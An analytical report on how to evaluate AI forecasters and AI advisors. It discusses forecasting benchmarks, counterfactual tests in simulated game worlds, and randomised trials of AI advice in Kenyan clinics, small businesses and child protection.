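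Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in its summer 2026 contest. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On short, public questions, then, the best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters.

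Some of that skill may come from copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price for its market questions, and copying it is a good strategy. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, beat the price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Using other people's forecasts well is a skill, but a government deciding whether to evacuate a city will seldom have a market price to copy.

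### Whether the skill carries over to unanswered questions

Skill on resolved questions may transfer to unresolved ones because good forecasters do much the same things whatever the question. They look for similar past cases, weigh new evidence against them and avoid claiming more certainty than they have. These habits still work when nobody will check the answer. A model that has shown them on thousands of resolved questions is therefore more likely to forecast well on unresolved ones than a model that hasn't. Consistency checks and reciprocal scoring can add some evidence where there are no answers.

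Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that although ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, most of those resolved so far are short-term questions with plenty of data. Decision-makers tend to need help when data are scarce and conditions are changing. Good Judgment has an interest in making this criticism, but short-term questions do resolve first.

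A benchmark rewards forecasting what will happen, including how people will respond to the danger. Suppose an AI advisor estimates the chance of famine in a district at 80% without extra aid and 10% with it, and is 90% sure that donors will send it. Its best answer on a benchmark is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80%, or 17%. A donor who mistook 17% for the risk without extra aid might decide not to send any, although the advisor estimates that risk at 80%.

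A better question for the donor is how likely famine is if no extra aid comes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

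A donor wants to know what would happen if aid were withheld from a particular district and everything else stayed the same. Resolved conditional questions can't test forecasts of this, and even an accurate answer to one, such as how likely famine is if no aid comes, may not tell the donor what they want to know. Donors tend to pass over milder cases, so famine may be less likely in districts that receive no aid than in those that do.

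Evidence from human forecasters is limited too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 people who forecast long-term risks to humanity in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, so their short-term accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts of the long-term risks.

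### Running the same world twice

An evaluator can save a computer game, change one thing and see the outcome with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) did this with Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight one another.

The researchers let the computer play each game to turn 60, saved it, and wrote a report of about 300 lines, with maps, on the state of the world and its history. Models read the report and forecast what would happen up to turn 270. In one game, a civilization called the Komi had 19 cities at turn 60, and one question was whether it would have more than 25 at turn 240. The researchers then continued the game and scored the forecasts. There were 4,655 yes-or-no questions about 11 worlds, plus 2,310 that required a range of numbers.

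The nine models in the main comparison made almost no mistakes on questions whose answers were in the report, so their errors came from forecasting rather than misreading. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the models' average of 0.264 at the longest range. Ten human volunteers also answered 24 of the numerical questions, and their combined forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the options.

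For the intervention pilots, Lee and her co-authors' method had four steps:

1. Copy the saved game at turn 60.
2. Change one thing in the copy, either by switching a civilization's government to a republic or by adding 500 gold to its treasury.
3. Ask each model for a forecast with and without being told about the change.
4. Continue the altered game and score both forecasts against what happens in it.

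If an event occurs in the altered game and a model raises its forecast from 40% to 50% when told of the change, its Brier score improves by 0.11, from 0.36 to 0.25. Knowing about the change slightly improved the average score of each of the nine models in both pilots, by 0.029–0.057 for the republic and 0.013–0.062 for the gold.

The researchers also checked whether an "if" in the question alone changed the answers. When they gave one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a condition that changed nothing, its score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, it rose to 0.360, which is much worse. The model was evidently responding to the content of the condition, but the control doesn't show that it responded correctly. A score of 0.360 is also hard to reconcile with the gains in the pilots, unless the researchers scored the control against the game in which the government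 had not changed.

Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations, too small to fully test causal forecasting. They also say that the benchmark cannot replace real-world tests. Freeciv is a simplified world with fixed rules, and its computer players follow set routines, so skill at forecasting them may not carry over to people who adapt. The researchers also continued each game only once, so war or luck could make the two versions differ for reasons that have little to do with the 500 gold.

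### A thousand replays

The institute's researchers fixed this in a longer paper that November, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). They replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event occurred in 30 replays, its true probability was about 3%, and they could score a forecast against that probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome. They tested 24 models, mostly on their lowest reasoning settings, in Freeciv and two other simulators.

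| Simulator | What the models forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity | 940 events with a true chance of 5% or less | Every model was too high on average: forecasts averaged 5–30%, and the true chance averaged 1.5% |
| Freeciv | How a newly revealed fact changes the chance of a later event | Models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and were no more accurate on average |
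| Starsim, a model of epidemics | Infections with and without a vaccination campaign | Every model with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine |

The errors on rare events would matter to an agency that sets its trigger by the cost-loss rule. If it acts whenever the forecast chance of a crisis is above 10%, a model that gives 15% when the true chance is 1.5% will keep sending aid where it is rarely needed. The agency couldn't safely correct this by dividing every forecast by ten, because the size of the error depended on how the researchers presented the questions. In a test with eight models, the error on rare events was more than twice as large when each question had its own prompt as when 50 shared one.

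The vaccination test is closest to the problem of famine aid. Each of four simulated regions had 5,000 people and a spreading disease. On day 21, a quarter, half or 90% of each population received a vaccine, and models forecast how many people would be newly infected by day 40 or 60. Running the simulation with and without the vaccine gave both Y(1) and Y(0), whereas the record of a real epidemic contains only one of them. More capable models generally made better forecasts in both cases. Without vaccination, however, only 7 of the 24 models beat textbook equations that used only the information in the report. An agency with a good epidemic model might do better to have the AI system run that model than to use the system's own estimate.

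### Skill across horizons and question types

Simulated worlds also allow a partial test of transfer, because the same models can answer short-range and long-range questions of several kinds. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) ran this test on an earlier set of models. They calculated the rank correlation between forecast accuracy and a general index of capability, where +1 means the more capable models forecast better and −1 means they forecast worse. For numerical forecasts in Freeciv, the correlation fell from +0.67 at the shortest range to −0.42 at the longest.

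The same reversal appeared in real data. Given the first 12 weeks of case counts from 1,339 measles seasons in the United States between 1928 and 1962, the more capable models did better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The researchers' explanation is that capable models detect exponential growth and extend it too far, when epidemics peak and decline. The reversal disappeared for artificial series that grew in a straight line before falling. It also mostly disappeared in measles when the researchers told the models that the numbers described a disease, as any real user would. Context did not always help. One model, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation, then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

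In the same study, the more capable models still had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions. ForecastBench has so far used only questions of this kind, so its ranking would not have revealed the problem. The institute planned to add numerical questions in autumn 2026.

The reversal is now in doubt. In November, with newer models and 1,000 replays, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models made better numerical forecasts in Freeciv at every range. On the same measles records, the models' upper estimates were usually too low. At 20 weeks, 82% of outcomes were above a level that the models gave at most a 25% chance of being exceeded. Both findings could hold if most forecasts were too low and a few were far too high. But an agency that had read only the first paper might have chosen a weaker model for its long-range forecasts, which would have looked like a mistake by November.

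*CivWorldBench* (2026), which tested 11 models in Freeciv, found that the models best at forecasting which events occur together were not consistently the best at forecasting the effects of an intervention. A donor choosing an AI advisor cares mainly about forecasting the effects of interventions, but live leaderboards measure something closer to forecasting which events occur together.

All the questions in these studies had answers. The studies measure how well forecasting skill transfers from short-term to long-term questions, or from one type of question to another, but nobody has measured how well it transfers to questions that never resolve.

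### Choosing the simulated world

Simulation provides the missing counterfactual, but the simulated world may not behave like the real one. Alexander suggests that this may matter less than it seems because, although the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the gap between a model's ordinary forecasts and its causal ones might be similar in both. That is possible, but checking it would require knowing the true effects of real-world interventions, which evaluators lack.

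Model rankings on simulated events carry over to real ones to some extent. Combined scores from the three simulators ranked models in much the same order as Metaculus's live contests (a rank correlation of 0.90 across 18 models) and the live benchmark Prophet Arena (0.86 across nine). The match with ForecastBench was much weaker (0.37 across 17). Much of the agreement may come from general capability, since better models tend to do better at everything. After controlling for general capability, Lee and colleagues could not rule out that the simulations added nothing beyond it.

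Familiarity with the game is another complication, since a country at war has no manual describing how it works. Models that scored higher on a test of 206 statements about how Micropolis works also made better forecasts of its moderately likely events, even after allowing for general capability.

The hardest part of simulating famine would be deciding how aid works. One team could assume World A, where aid prevents three-quarters of the crises it reaches, and another could assume World B, where it prevents none. Both simulators would reproduce the same record of 200 districts. An AI advisor whose recommendations assumed that aid works would do well in the first simulator and badly in the second, so its score would measure how closely its assumptions matched those of the people who built the simulator.

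Randomised trials could narrow the choice of simulator. A simulator in which early cash had no effect on what families ate would conflict with the results from Nepal and Bangladesh. But those trials were too small to measure deaths and took place in conditions far from famine, so simulator builders would still have to guess at the effects that matter most.

An agency could instead test its advisors in many simulators, with aid ranging from useless in some to highly effective in others. If one advisor performed best in all of them, the agency could prefer it without knowing which simulator was closest to the truth. If the best advisor changed with the assumed effect of aid, the agency would at least know that it needed a trial to measure that effect.

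## Trials of AI advice

Tests on future and simulated events measure how often an AI advisor is right, but not whether people who receive its advice make better decisions or whether anyone is better off as a result. To find out, researchers can run a trial in which a randomly chosen group receives the advice and the rest do not.

Advice from an advisor who is more accurate than the official doesn't always lead to better decisions. Suppose that in 100 decisions an official alone would be right 80 times and the advisor 90 times. They are both right in 75 cases, only the advisor is right in 15 and only the official is right in 5. An official who always follows the advice gets 90 right. But an official who follows it in only 3 of the 15 cases where only the advisor is right, and in 4 of the 5 where the advisor is wrong and the official would have been right, gets 79 right, one fewer than with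 no advice.

### An AI safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with about four years of training see most patients. In January 2025 it introduced a new version of AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. A green tick means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may reject the advice.

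*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the AI tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic, and doctors who didn't know which clinicians had it graded the notes from 5,666 visits. In March and April, the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnosis errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was about one for every 14 patients.

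In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI, a difference that chance could explain. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, whether or not they could see the alerts. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the management campaign.

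Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among patients whose clinicians had AI, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could also be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 40% of patients. OpenAI funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, with patient outcomes as its main measure. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers and analysed 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or suffered a harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

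Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups drew on the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Because the estimate changed direction after adjustment, it is weak evidence of a benefit. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures. An effect that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller improvement is still possible.

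The timing of the second trial may also have hidden some of the benefit. It began four days after the first study ended, in largely the same clinics. During the first study, clinicians with AI learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. If the new randomisation put some of these clinicians in the control group, they may have kept their better habits.

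### Grading the notes instead of the patients

In both studies, graders rated the AI group's work more highly, but patients did not clearly do better.

| | First study | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Graded diagnosis | 16% fewer errors with AI | Odds of a good rating 74% higher with AI |
| Graded treatment | 13% fewer errors with AI | Odds of a good rating 71% higher with AI |
| Patient outcomes | Not feeling better: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failed: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

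This result is consistent with the grades being either an excellent guide to patients' health or a useless one. If treatment errors were the only reason patients in the first study failed to improve, cutting those errors by 13% would have reduced the share not feeling better from 4.3% to about 3.7%, close to the 3.8% that Penda recorded.

The grades may also overstate how much care improved. The graders saw only the notes, and by the end of the first study clinicians with AI were writing longer ones, typically about 600 characters against 490. A fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32%, but a grader can't tell whether a clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. In the second trial, Agweyu and colleagues also checked specific practices, such as prescribing antibiotics and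 malaria drugs and diagnosing child malnutrition, and found no clear improvement, although some of the checks covered few patients.

The graders often disagreed. Korom and colleagues had two doctors grade some of the visits and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was only 0.22–0.29 for whether a visit contained an error. Graders found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, so two doctors would agree about 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.22 means they agreed about 61% of the time.

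Random disagreement between graders matters less in a trial than in judging a single visit. If graders make the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, the trial will usually underestimate the difference between the groups, but a large sample can still reveal it. A shared preference for long notes is more serious because it favours the group with longer notes, and adding graders who share it won't remove the bias.

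Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the notes. The models agreed with the doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other, and the models' grades showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, of 19–22%. But clinicians in the AI group had revised their notes in response to feedback from another OpenAI model. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the grading models may therefore have favored notes that followed a similar model's feedback.

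Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Patients who, in the graders' judgement, had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they were content to have got the medicines they wanted. An evaluator who treated a visit to another clinic as a sign of bad care would have favoured the worse prescriptions.

Grading is even less reliable when the AI system is more accurate than the grader. If an advisor is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a grader is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the grader will mark 23% of the advisor's answers wrong. In 83% of those cases, the mistake will be the grader's. A perfect advisor would score 80%, while one that gave the same answers as the grader, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. Explanations from the advisor could help the grader recognize correct answers, but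 a persuasive explanation could also lead the grader to accept a wrong answer.

### A business mentor that helped some and hurt others

Even a perfect grader of the advice could miss what happens when people use it. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly assigned 322 to receive an AI mentor on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other 318 to receive a standard business guide, which owners seldom use. They then surveyed both groups about their revenue and profits four times over about two months.

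On average, the mentor had no detectable effect. The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses that were above and below the median before the trial. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that the mentor made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better. After correction for the number of comparisons, the loss remained statistically significant (p = 0.02) but the gain did not (p = 0.09), according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues.

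Owners of stronger and weaker businesses had asked the mentor similar questions and received similar advice. A model trained to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak did no better than guessing. The difference seems to lie in which of the mentor's suggestions, about two dozen per owner on average, the owners chose. Among the weaker businesses, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those with the mentor. Lower prices reduce profits unless they bring in enough new customers. Stronger businesses more often made changes specific to their trade, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

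This explanation is less certain than the difference in results because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote. The owners reported their own earnings, and most were young and had been to college. The mentor used a 2023 model, and a current one might ask more about a business before suggesting a discount. But a test of the advice alone would have given the mentor the same score for both groups, although the mentor appears to have harmed one of them.

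### Child protection, courts and personal choices

The clearest evidence that algorithmic advice can improve outcomes comes from child protection. In the United States, social workers have minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of suspected abuse. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in one county. In a random set of cases, teams could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would later enter foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

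Children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more cases overall. Hospital records are a much better outcome measure here than a grader's opinion or the agency's own findings, because the teams making the decisions don't write them. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that having the score let them concentrate on what had changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score automatically would have produced worse results than letting the teams use it.

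*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. This result is encouraging, but maltreatment reports are harder to interpret than hospital admissions, because removing a child from home may reduce reports about the family whether or not foster care was the better choice.

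Results from the courts are weaker. Dyevre's research review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the Dane County trial, where a risk score brought no significant improvement, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with a language model would have led to worse decisions, though they tested the model in 2024. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from a trial of the same kind of score, found that the score's recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime was considered very harmful. Whether such advice is good therefore depends partly on how harmful one considers a new crime, a value judgment that a trial can't settle.

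In an Oxford-led randomised trial, members of the public who asked AI chatbots about medical symptoms made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as a web search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

### Why grave decisions are the hardest to test

These trials worked because clinics and child-protection teams make thousands of similar decisions. Suppose good advice would raise the share of right decisions about famine from 60% to 80%, a very large improvement. A trial would need about 160 decisions to have a good chance of detecting it. A government that made two such decisions a year would need 80 years, and evaluators would still have to be able to tell eventually which decisions were right.

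Rare harms are hard to study even in a busy clinic. In the second Penda trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. Detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Grave decisions also differ more from one another than clinic visits do. Advice that helped in a drought could fail in a siege, so an average over both would be of little use in predicting how well advice would work in the next crisis. The Kenyan business trial shows how an average can hide harm, which its researchers could detect only because they had hundreds of businesses in each half of the sample.

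Randomisation is also harder when the stakes are high. Few ministers would agree to have a relevant warning withheld at random. Ministers in the control group might ask a colleague who had seen the warning, or consult another AI system. Some comparisons are impossible for legal reasons. Grimon and Mills, for example, could not test a version in which the algorithm alone decided which families to investigate.

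Models also change faster than researchers can finish a trial. The second Penda trial tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

### What agencies could do instead

An agency can record an advisor's recommendation for every decision but show it in only a random half. Evaluators can then compare similar cases across the two halves, such as those in which the advisor recommended action. Hospitals can do the same with alerts, and Penda did so in its first study by recording the alerts that the control group could not see.

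Those records also show the ethical problem with withholding alerts. A young adult with chest pain in the control group died after the system had produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Nobody knows whether the alerts would have saved the patient. An agency could protect people by showing the most urgent warnings to everybody, but then the trial couldn't measure the effect of those warnings.

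People's responses to advice also change as they get used to it, which can distort a trial's results. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this. The invented error rates below show why it matters.

| Person making the decision | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Has never had advice | 20% |
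| Has advice for the first time | 12% |
| Has had advice for months and still has it | 16% |
| Had advice for months but doesn't have it now | 25% |

An agency that adopted the advisor permanently would cut its error rate by 4 percentage points, from 20% to 16%. Suppose a trial shows and hides advice at random for the same people, and they come to rely on it as much as if they always had it. They would lose some of their skill and make errors in 25% of decisions without advice, so the trial would measure a benefit of 9 points. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people advice throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. This design needs many decision-makers, so it would suit a network of clinics better than a single ministry.

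Before officials see the advice, a ministry could at least record what they would do without it. If they make 40 decisions and the advice changes six, only those six outcomes can differ because of it, and evaluators can examine them closely. The evaluators still won't observe what would have happened under the original choice. Officials who know that advice is coming may also think less carefully about their first answer, or feel bound to defend it.

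*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used this approach in an experiment with 572 people, about a quarter of whom served as human advisors. The rest decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Those assigned an advisor stated a first choice before talking to ChatGPT or another person. People preferred the AI advice, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give, so satisfaction with an advisor is a poor measure of its influence. The control group made only a final choice, so comparisons with it also include any effect of stating a preference first.

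Agencies can also test AI advice on smaller decisions and pool the results. An aid agency rarely decides how to respond to a famine, but it often decides which district to survey next or which clinic to restock. Several agencies could randomise which of hundreds of these decisions get AI advice, and record the results in the same way. If the advice led to worse choices, they would have a good reason not to use it in a famine. If it helped, they would still have to assume that the benefit carried over to decisions with higher stakes, which more senior people make under more political pressure.

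They can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the benefit changes as the decisions become more serious. Korom and colleagues found no obvious trend in benefit across visits that graders rated low, medium and high urgency. But these were all visits to outpatient clinics, where even the most urgent case involved one patient.
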